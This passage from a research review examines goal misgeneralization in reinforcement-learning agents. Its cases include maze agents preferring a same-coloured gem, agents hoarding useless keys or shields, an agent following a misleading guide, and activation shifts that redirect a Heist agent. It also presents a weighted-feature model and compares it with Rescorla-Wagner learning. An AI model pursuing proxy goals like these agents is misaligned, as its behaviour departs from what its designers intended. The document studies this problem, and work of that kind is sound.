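Ramanauskas and Şimşek have a simpler explanation. They think each agent learned to detect the line mainly through one color channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent that relied on the red channel would detect the yellow gem but not the green line, so it would go to the gem. An agent that relied on the green channel would detect both, and they think these were the agents that preferred the green line.

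In the second case, the green channel alone can't explain the agent's preference for the line, because a pure green line and a pure yellow gem are equally bright in that channel. The agent must also have responded to shape, or to a pattern that combines shape and color, such as a diagonal streak of green.

If it was a combined pattern, the table is misleading, because it lists shape as a feature independent of colour. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see the shape of a blue line on a black background, so the shape can't attract it. A researcher who ran the four-combination test on "colour" and "shape" might then find a strong interaction and conclude that the agent multiplies the two features, when it was responding to a single feature the researcher hadn't listed.

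The background affects which channel is useful, because a line stands out only in channels where it differs from its surroundings. The game's nine textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why so few agents preferred the red line in the first test. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, but more agents lost their capabilities.

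The prototype account allows for an effect of background, because it gives less weight to features that the target shares with its surroundings. But anyone using the account to make predictions would have to measure those shared features in the channels that the network receives, because the description "reach the yellow line" is the same for every background.

### What the colour channels do not explain

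If channels explain the agents' choices, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Both preferences would come from relying on the green channel, where a red line on black is invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on the 100 agents trained with black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. In a linear regression, preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

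This supports the explanation reasonably well, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. Chance in the tests can't account for much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship may explain some of it.

Some agents also clearly broke the pattern. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel alone couldn't have seen the red line and should have chosen the gem. Agent-8894 seems to have used both channels and given shape more weight than either. For example, weights of 3 for shape, 2 for green and 1 for red would give the green line a score of 5, the red line 4 and the yellow gem 3, which matches the agent's preferences.

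Agent-8894 is therefore a good candidate for an agent whose goal is a cluster of features, but its choices aren't evidence that it uses a prototype rather than stored examples. Each of the three objects differs from the training target in exactly one of the features in the table. Under the product rule, the agent would prefer the object whose one mismatch mattered least, which could give the same order of preference.

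Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain the result of a third experiment. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. In the red channel, the yellow line looks just like the training target, so an agent that used only that channel should have chosen it.

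Some agents may have learned to avoid green. In other tests, agents trained on red lines chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, so they stepped on the other line less often than they would have by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line could have led them to avoid it too. Green would then have a negative weight in a weighted sum.

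This wouldn't explain Agent-1983, which also trained on red lines. Although none of its targets had contained any blue, it capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one, and it even slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem.

### How the random seed changes the goal

The agents in each experiment learned from the same kind of target on the same kinds of background, so neither the frequency nor the salience of the features can explain why some agents relied on red and others on green. The prototype account needs another factor to explain this difference.

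The starting weights could provide one. If a red signal and a green signal of equal strength replace the coin and the wall in the earlier linear model, gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. Weights that start at 0.02 for red and 0.005 for green end at about 0.51 and 0.49, so the initial difference hardly matters.

A second layer changes this. Suppose each signal now passes through two weights in turn, which start out equal to each other, and their product is the signal's total weight. Each total weight then grows in proportion to its current size, so the ratio between red and green never changes. If the totals again start at 0.02 and 0.005, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Training turns a tiny random difference into a large one, even though red and green are equally good guides throughout.

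Real agents are far more complicated, but the example shows how identical training data can produce different weightings. The prototype account is compatible with this, but the weights would then reflect accidents from before training began as well as what was typical of the target. Someone with complete statistics on the training targets still couldn't predict which channel a particular agent would use.

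Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seeds changed both the starting weights and the training mazes, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) varied starting weights and the order of the data separately. It trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of parentheses. In training, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses worked as well as checking that they were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they disagreed about strings such as ")(", which passes the first check but fails the second.

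For each network design, Li and colleagues combined five sets of starting weights with three orders of the same data. Starting weights and data order had about equally large effects. In the most extreme cases, changing just one of them altered a network's accuracy on the ambiguous strings, as judged by the nesting rule, by more than 90 percentage points. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, whereas those with two layers tended towards it.

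Seeds don't always have such large effects. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds and reached almost identical accuracy. They then tested whether each copy matched a new object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. On average the copies chose shape 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or two to three items on the 50-item test. All 15 copies preferred shape, but the strength of the preference varied with the seed.

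The agent's choice of the yellow gem is weak evidence that networks generally favour colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape usually outweighed colour in maze agents too, when red, green and blue objects each used a single colour channel. Yellow uses two, which may have given colour an advantage in the original test.

Variation between seeds is also a problem outside toy mazes. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. On one behavioural measure, results varied more between seeds than between objectives. For the objective based on accuracy, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have suggested an effect in either direction. The online version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* cites a similar result for 25 copies of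 the language model BERT. A correlation used to measure their gender bias ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7 depending on the seed.

### One channel or several

To look for rarer behaviours, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White fills all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to detect it. Each agent then chose between two objects in 11 tests.

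Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both had a very high preference for blue lines. When the choice was between a red line and a green one, Agent-1278 lost its capabilities, while Agent-410 still reached a line without trouble. Agent-1278 behaved as if it followed a rule based on blue that didn't apply when neither line was blue. Agent-410 behaved more like an agent with a cluster of features in which blue has the largest weight but red or green is enough. The two agents were hard to tell apart as long as one of the lines was blue. In the CoinRun experiments, it was similarly hard to tell a rule based on the wall from a sum of features dominated by the wall.

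Other agents needed more than one channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel, but it strongly favoured purple lines, which combine red and blue. It could have been adding up the channels and heading for a line only when the total was high enough, which would produce the same behaviour as a rule that requires two channels. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test, as if any channel were enough.

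Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. It may have relied on blue, which a yellow line lacks, but then Agent-1278 should have done the same. Agent-1278 evidently either didn't strongly prefer the gem or couldn't reach it reliably, perhaps because it needed a line as well as blue. Outliers like these are hard to interpret because each is a single network, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not examine their internals.

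Agent-6406 preferred cyan lines to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. These circular preferences hint at a more serious problem for the prototype account, because an agent that gives each object a single score and chooses the higher one can't have them. But the preferences were so slight that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed them to chance.

An agent that chooses each object half the time may be weighing the objects' features evenly or switching between two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain which one they chose. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may play a part. For the maze agents, one could check whether the same agent repeats its choice in the same maze, and whether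 small changes to the maze reverse that choice.

The data from the 512 agents could also support a version of the four-combination test, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek used them mainly to look for outliers. Red, yellow, purple and white lines all have the right shape and contain red. Yellow adds green, purple adds blue, and white adds both. The tests link these four lines, either by comparing them directly or by comparing them with a white gem, so the data could be used to estimate how much blue adds to a line's attraction with and without green. If an agent uses a weighted sum, blue should increase the log odds by the same amount in both cases. If it accepts any channel, blue should add almost nothing once green is present, whereas blue should add more with green than without it if the agent needs several channels. The analysis would have to allow for accidental contact with the other object,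 which keeps even the strongest preferences close to 80% and so makes large effects look smaller.

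## Agents that pursue keys, shields or a guide

A yellow gem shares a colour with the yellow line that the maze agent learned to seek. Other agents pursue things that are neither part of their target nor similar to it, because getting those things used to be a step towards reward. These cases are hard to explain with the prototype account, which describes a target's features but not the means of reaching it.

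### Keys with nothing left to open

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests by adapting Heist, another maze game. The mouse picks up any key it walks over. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving the remaining chests unopened.

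Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, point out that picking up several keys in a row can be part of the best route, because a short detour for extra keys can speed up the opening of later chests. Only keys beyond the number of chests are certain to be useless. The researchers model the wrong goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.25, a key is worth three chests. This reward is a weighted sum over different objects, not over the features of one target.

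The agent's average return was much lower in the test than in training. Delay can't explain much of the drop, because at the training discount factor (0.999 per step), a 50-step detour before the last chest would reduce that chest's value by only about 5%. Either the agent left many chests unopened or the test mazes had fewer chests that it could open.

The pursuit of displayed keys is more informative, because it suggests that the agent responds to anything that looks like a key, whether or not it can be collected. In training, the agent had plenty of chests to open with its keys, so the display probably never showed many at once. In the test, the display filled up. If each displayed key attracts the agent a little, a row of them could attract it more than a single chest does. One could test this by varying the number of displayed keys without changing the maze.

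### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues created a similar problem by running an agent in longer episodes than it had trained on. Their game uses a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield are destroyed. It can carry up to ten shields. Monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

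The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst run for each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had little experience of a world without them. Later in the test, when these agents had often destroyed all the monsters, they kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

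The short-episode agents responded partly to the change. Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. Because the published results are averages over eight agents, each agent's attraction to shields may have weakened when the monsters disappeared, or some agents may have learned the right condition while others had not. A version of the four-combination test would help distinguish these explanations. It would place an agent at equal distances from a shield and an apple, with and without monsters on the grid, and compare its choices for each run separately.

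### Following the wrong guide

The shield experiment was designed to produce misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found another case in an existing agent that other researchers had trained to learn by watching others. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world, 32 metres square and full of obstacles, and must visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the correct order, but it could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone.

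In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent's input includes its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake.

The agent never received any reward directly from the partner. But the network was also trained to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made the partner more salient. The result is therefore only weak evidence that networks naturally learn to follow guides.

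The partner can also be described as a feature of the target, because the correct sphere was usually the one the partner had just visited, much as the coin in CoinRun was always beside a wall. On this view, the agent has at least two cues to the next sphere, the partner and its own memory of the order, since it carries on when the partner disappears. A partner that led correctly for one round and wrongly afterwards would make the two cues conflict. The anti-expert doesn't create this conflict, because the agent paired with it never sees the correct order.

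### A network with several targets

In 2026, researchers trained a smaller network on the original Heist game to extend the work on the cheese-seeking mouse. A level has up to three keys, which open matching locks in a fixed order (blue, green, red). The agent gets its reward when it reaches the gem behind the locks. The network mastered the game after about 800 million steps.

The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm contained one of the three keys or the gem, and their positions changed between trials. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. In training, a key presumably always meant that a lock was in the way, so the agent had no chance to learn that keys are sometimes useless.

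To change the agent's choice, the researchers added the same number to every value in one layer of the network. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze, so the change affected its choice of target more than its ability to navigate.

Part of the explanation is that the network used the same channels for all four objects. When the researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, activity in these channels rose and fell in parallel, with correlations above 0.93, but at a different level for each object. The channels also had strongly negative values over parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, which moved towards zero as it collected objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a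 level to −0.8 near the end. Raising all the values therefore makes the network's activity look like that of a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next.

Another experiment set these channels' values to zero over chosen parts of the maze. The agent then avoided those parts, whichever object was there. The channels seem to mark places that are still worth visiting, largely regardless of what makes them so.

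This partly resembles what a weighted sum requires, a single internal quantity that determines where the agent goes. But if the four targets were arranged along one scale, increasing the shift should move the agent through them in order. In the last convolutional layer, getting the agent to choose the red key required a shift in the opposite direction from the green key, which the researchers could not fully explain. In an earlier layer, choices of the red key peaked at 75% when 0.30 was added, and choices of the gem peaked at 12% when 0.40 was added. Most of the results also come from one copy of one network, and the larger shifts may have pushed it into states that never occur in normal play.

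The method may not work for other agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Trying to redirect the agent by locating its representations of instrumental goals (things worth having as a means to something else) had little success, but changing a small subset of its weights did alter which rewards it pursued.

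### What the prototype would be a prototype of

If the stored prototype describes the rewarded object, the account does not predict that agents will pursue keys or shields, because keys are not a feature of chests and shields are not a feature of apples. The account can explain this behaviour only if the prototype describes a different category.

One candidate is the moment of reward. Whenever a chest opens, the agent is next to it and has at least one key, so a typical rewarded moment includes a key in the display. This version explains why keys should matter, and it makes predictions that could easily turn out to be wrong. An agent that spends its keys as it goes will usually have only a few at such moments. Holding ten is therefore atypical, so the agent should stop collecting keys at about the usual number, and it should stop collecting shields for the same reason. In Heist, the agent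 has already used all its keys by the time it reaches the gem, so a situation with a blue key in view is unlike the rewarded ones.

A broader candidate is everything that led to reward. The table compares the predictions of each version with what the agents did.

| What the prototype describes | Surplus keys | Shields without monsters | Heist without locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded object | Ignores them | Ignores them | Gem first |
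| The moment of reward | Stops at the usual number | Stops at the usual number | Gem first |
| Everything that led to reward | Either | Either | Any object first |
| *Observed behaviour* | Collects them all | Collects too many | Blue key first, 93% of the time |

The typical features of the moment of reward explain poorly what these agents pursue. The failure is clearest in Heist, because nobody reported how many keys or shields the other agents usually held in training. A weighted sum that gave more points for every additional key wouldn't depend on the usual number, but it would no longer describe a typical rewarded moment, and it still wouldn't explain why the Heist agent prefers the blue key to the gem.

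The broadest version fits all the results only because it excludes so little. With a discount of 0.999 per step, something that happens 100 steps before a reward still gets about 90% of the credit. The category then includes nearly every situation in a successful episode, most of which are corridors and walls. To explain why the agent doesn't pursue corridors, the account has to use the other half of Rosch and Mervis's proposal and give weight only to features that were less common in situations that did not lead to reward. Typicality then measures how much better things usually went when a feature was present, which is very close to what the critic already estimates. Saying that the agent seeks situations typical of those that led to reward would mean little more than saying that it seeks what predicted reward in training, and supporters of almost any theory could agree with that.

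The prototype account still leads to one prediction that could well be wrong. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the agent is holding a key. The lamp is on at every reward, so it is as typical of success as the key, but it has no effect on reward. If the agent's goal is a prototype, the agent should make some effort to light the lamp even when it can do so without getting a key. An agent that had learned only which actions bring reward would have no reason to. Researchers would have to examine the actor's choices, because a critic could sensibly use the lamp to predict reward whether or not the goal is a prototype.

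The account could instead assume that the agent has a separate prototype for each step of a task, such as "time to fetch the blue key". This fits the Heist results better than a single prototype does, since shifting a layer's activity seemed to move the agent from one step to another. But if researchers identify the steps by watching what the agent pursues, the account will again fit any behavior. To make it testable, they would have to define the steps from the structure of the game before testing the agent.

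### Whether a means acquires value of its own

Langosco and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the agent pursues keys because collecting them is less sparse than opening chests and still correlated with it in training. On this view, the agent comes to value keys for their own sake, and not only as a means of opening chests.

The frequencies only modestly support this. Each opened chest uses up one key, so an agent can't open more chests than it has collected keys. But a skilled agent in the training mazes uses nearly all its keys, so the two events are about equally common. An untrained agent wandering around would come across chests twice as often as keys.

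A better explanation may be that keys limited the reward during training. In a maze with three keys and six chests, an agent that misses a key opens one fewer chest, while an agent that misses a chest can open another and loses only time. The number of keys collected therefore predicts the return almost perfectly. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys have no use, but nothing in training distinguished useful keys from useless ones.

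The critic could lead the agent to act on this regularity. When the agent picks up a key, the critic's estimate of future reward should rise, and the actor learns from that increase much as it would from a reward. An agent trained this way could keep treating keys as valuable after the chests have run out. This is a conjecture, because Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun. An easy test would be to check whether the critic's estimate in Keys and Chests still rises with each surplus key.

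Shields fit the same explanation, and frequency is again not the main factor. A monster can hit an unprotected agent turn after turn, so one shield can save more points than one apple earns. The partner gives the strongest support for frequency as an explanation, because the agent can see at every step how well it is keeping up but receives rewards only at the spheres.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward function counts value, meaning the future reward that a state makes possible, as reward. Their mistaken reward function is, up to a change of scale, (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, where β measures the degree of confusion between the two. They apply it to a world with three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through a means state with a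 reward of −1, reaches an end state with a large reward M, and then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and it takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. Going round the whole cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the mistaken reward function gives 5 points for being at the means. Under this function, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward will therefore stay there forever and receive a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world even slight confusion has this effect if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

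Their theorem is about agents with a wrong reward function, and the agents in this section had correct ones. But it suggests that valuing a means will do the most damage when the means is easy to repeat and the end is not. That was true of surplus keys and of a partner who never leaves, but not of the training mazes, where the keys soon ran out.

One case involved no reward, so neither frequency nor learned value can explain it. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3, in which the computer first asked for the values of the two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it still produced a question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples were in the prompt, so they didn't change the model's weights. But every example contained a question,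 which made a question typical of the pattern, and generalizing from either a prototype or a set of remembered examples would produce one. Gopher was not simply copying the most common pattern, because it produced the correct number of questions for one and three unknowns.

Keys can also attract a language model that has had no reward training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through grids presented as text. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 of 100 runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the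 key seem important. If they didn't, the key's attraction must come from the model's earlier training, where keys were presumably worth having because they usually opened something.

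## Predicting what 298 agents will seek

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what agents would pursue from descriptions of their training. This is harder than watching an agent hoard keys and then finding a reason in its training mazes. They trained 298 agents on many sequences of targets and built a model that scores each object by a weighted sum of its features. The prototype account has the same form, so the model's successes and failures are the most direct evidence available on whether a weighted sum describes agents' goals.

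### One target, then another

The mazes are grids of 8 by 8 squares, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees a picture in which each square takes up 16 by 16 pixels. Each training target was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, which makes twelve possible targets. Some agents trained on a single target, and others trained on one target and then on a second. In some training runs the maze also contained a distractor, an object that wasn't the target.

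The tests added one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing each pair and recorded how often it reached one object, the other or neither.

Brown and Young summarized the results with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent picks one over the other. Reaching neither object counts as an option with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent would more often ignore the object than pursue it. When they computed an agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs, the scores correctly predicted its favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

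These agents therefore mostly have a consistent ranking, not circular preferences like those Agent-6406 seemed to have. Every account that gives an object a single attraction requires a consistent ranking, so this finding doesn't favour prototypes over stored examples or rules.

The agents were also more selective than their training required. Most objects had negative scores, even though an agent that had seen only one kind of object could have learned to approach anything that wasn't a wall. Agents trained on targets with more varied features pursued more objects.

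### Shape and colour

An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Every target was red in both cases, so red was equally frequent, but it influenced the agent's preferences much more when the target was a diamond than when it was a cross.

Shape guided choices more than colour did, on average, across all the agents trained on one target without distractors. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, and agents trained on black targets relied on shape instead. This fits Rosch and Mervis's proposal that a feature counts for less if neighbouring categories share it. But it isn't a clean test of the proposal, because the network may have failed to distinguish black objects from the walls.

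The preference for shape seems to contradict the earlier maze experiment, in which agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention an argument that this choice was to be expected, because an agent observes colour directly but has to learn to recognize shape. If that were the only factor, agents should have preferred colour in Brown and Young's mazes too.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal. The earlier agents often couldn't see the line, while Brown and Young drew their mazes at a size where every shape stayed visible. Yellow also had the advantage of filling two colour channels. The original experiment used only one target shape, a thin diagonal line. Brown and Young's results show that this is risky, since a researcher would have concluded that colour beats shape after testing only red diamonds, and the opposite after testing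 only red crosses.

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the biases of convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters everywhere. Ritter and colleagues found that image classifiers of this type often prefer shape. But the agent that chose the gem also had a convolutional network, so these biases can't fully explain the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified mazes may not have been varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expected more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

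### Early targets block later ones

Agents trained on two targets in sequence kept much of what they had learned from the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage.

The more surprising results came from targets that shared a feature. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. On average, across all the two-target sequences without distractors, the preference for a shared feature grew, while the preference for the new feature stayed weaker than it would have been if the targets had had nothing in common.

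Psychologists call this blocking. In an experiment that Leon Kamin reported in 1969, rats received a foot shock after one signal, A, and later after A and a new signal, B, presented together. They learned very little about B, although a shock had followed it every time. According to *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996), Kamin's intuition was that animals learn about events only to the extent that they are surprising. On this view, the rats had no reason to learn about B because they already expected the shock after A.

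Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. The associative strength V of a signal measures how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome. After each trial, the strength of signal A changes by

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, α depends on the salience of the signal, β depends on the outcome, and V_T is the total strength of all signals present. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call the use of this total by far the most important feature of the theory, because earlier theories had compared λ with the strength of each signal separately. If A's strength has already reached λ when B appears, λ − V_T is zero and B gains no strength.

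The equation also explains overshadowing, in which a salient signal keeps an animal from learning much about a weaker signal that accompanies it from the start. The salient signal gains strength faster and uses up most of λ before the other has gained much. The red cross and red diamond agents fit this description if the cross is more salient than red and the diamond is less so. Siegel and Allan note that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is equivalent to the delta rule, a standard method for training simple networks. The earlier linear model, which gave most of its weight to the wall and little to the coin, was therefore a case of overshadowing.

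### How the model works

Brown and Young call their model latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten hidden numbers, the vector w, and calculates how training should change w, without simulating the agent's 4.8 million network weights.

An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is

v = φ · Sw

S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table that is the same for every agent. Multiplying w by S gives a value for each of the ten features, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If two objects have values v₁ and v₂, the model predicts that the agent will reach the first with probability e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂ + 1). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

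The model then needs a rule for how training changes w. With only the target in the maze, the probability of reaching it is Π = e^v / (1 + e^v). The model assumes that training increases

J = Π + τh(Π)

The second term contains the entropy h, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the target or not. It stops the target's value from growing forever. Differentiating J with respect to w gives the direction and size of each change:

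(1 − τv) × Π(1 − Π) × Sᵀφ

Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The last factor, Sᵀφ, sets the direction, which stays the same during training on one target. The first factor shrinks as the target's value v grows, reaching zero at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so learning stops when the target's value reaches about 1.43.

Training on a target therefore moves w in a straight line until the target's value reaches 1.43. The settings of w that give the target this value form a flat surface. Sᵀφ is perpendicular to that surface, so w takes the shortest path to it, which is called a projection. Training on a second target projects w onto another surface, starting from where the first stage ended.

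If w starts at zero, the projection leads to a simple formula for the value of any other object φ′ after training on φ:

v′ = 1.43 × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The matrix SSᵀ works as a table of similarities. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature guides generalization, and its other entries measure how much training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.

Take an agent trained on a red cross. The entry for red with itself is 4.516, the entry for the cross with itself is 8.882, and the entry for red with the cross is −0.414. The denominator is then 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. For a blue cross, the numerator adds the entries that link blue and the cross with red and the cross:

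−0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866

A blue cross is therefore worth 1.43 × 7.866 / 12.570, or about 0.90. The same calculation gives a red diamond about 0.42. When the agent reaches one of the two, it should reach the blue cross about 62% of the time.

The fitted model starts each of the ten hidden numbers at −0.372 rather than zero, which reflects that an untrained agent pursues nothing in particular. If training continues until learning stops, a blue cross is worth about 0.57 and a red diamond about −0.94. The agent should then choose the blue cross over the red diamond about 82% of the time, and should usually ignore a red diamond when it is the only object present.

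### What the network treats as similar

The diagonal of SSᵀ ranks the features that appeared in training. The cross is first (8.88), followed by the ring (6.14), the plus (6.12), blue (4.84), red (4.52), the diamond (3.50) and black (1.59). Shapes usually rank above colours, but blue and red both rank above the diamond.

The other entries show some resemblances that people wouldn't expect. The entry is almost exactly zero for the hollow diamond and the ordinary diamond, but 0.73 for the hollow diamond and the ring. The ordinary diamond's closest match is the circle, at 1.28. When shapes are drawn on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, the network may respond more to whether a shape is filled in than to its outline. As with "yellow" in the earlier maze, the network may not use the features that researchers list.

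These entries improve the model's predictions. Brown and Young measured error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero for a perfect match. The full model had an error of 0.1513, compared with 0.1765 for a version in which features couldn't affect each other.

The saliency matrix also predicted much of what new agents would pursue, which helps answer the complaint that salience explains everything after the fact. Brown and Young fitted the matrix to three quarters of the agents and used it to predict the preferences of the rest. The average error was 0.1532, barely higher than when they fitted the matrix to all the agents. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.3679.

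When the model was fitted to all the agents, ignoring runs that reached neither object, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 79.03% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The Elo scores were more accurate, but they were based on other choices by the same agent, while the model used only a description of the agent's training.

### Error correction or averaging

The model's learning rule is very close to Rescorla and Wagner's. Suppose features don't affect each other, so that S has a salience sᵢ for each feature and zeros elsewhere. A small step of training then changes the value of each feature of the target in proportion to

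sᵢ² × τΠ(1 − Π) × (1/τ − v)

The squared salience replaces α, 1/τ replaces λ, and the target's total value replaces V_T. The middle factor replaces β, although it varies during training. The full matrix adds the effects of features on each other.

The order of targets matters when they share a feature, because the rule uses the total. The table shows the results of applying the fitted similarity matrix to four training sequences, starting from zero.

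| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two rows show overshadowing, since red is worth 0.80 after training with a diamond but 0.47 after training with a cross. The third row shows blocking. After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.60 because it is red. The agent therefore has less left to learn, and the cross ends up worth 0.36 instead of 0.97. If the red cross comes first, the cross keeps most of its value.

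An agent that stored the average of its targets would end up with the same weights whichever target came first. An agent that gave more weight to recent targets would favor the later feature. The real agents favored the earlier one when their two targets shared a feature, and features of the second target were often worth much less than they would have been in the first. When the targets shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

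The agents valued the new feature much less when the two targets shared a feature than when they didn't, as error correction predicts. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, which Brown and Young note could make early values persist and later ones weaker. But a general loss of this kind should weaken a new feature whether or not the targets have anything in common, so it wouldn't by itself explain the difference.

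A theory based on attention is harder to rule out. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals stop attending to signals that predict an outcome less well than the others present. On this theory, the rats learned little about B because they paid little attention to it, not because A had used up the available strength. Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both explanations and conclude that blocking probably has several causes. Brown and Young's model keeps salience fixed throughout training, so it can't represent a network that becomes less sensitive to a feature because another is more useful.

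Averaging has also had trouble explaining how people and animals learn categories. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower (1988) in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but people who saw that symptom diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple network trained with the Rescorla-Wagner rule produced the same error. Someone who only tracked how often the symptom occurred with each disease would have had no reason to favor the rare one.

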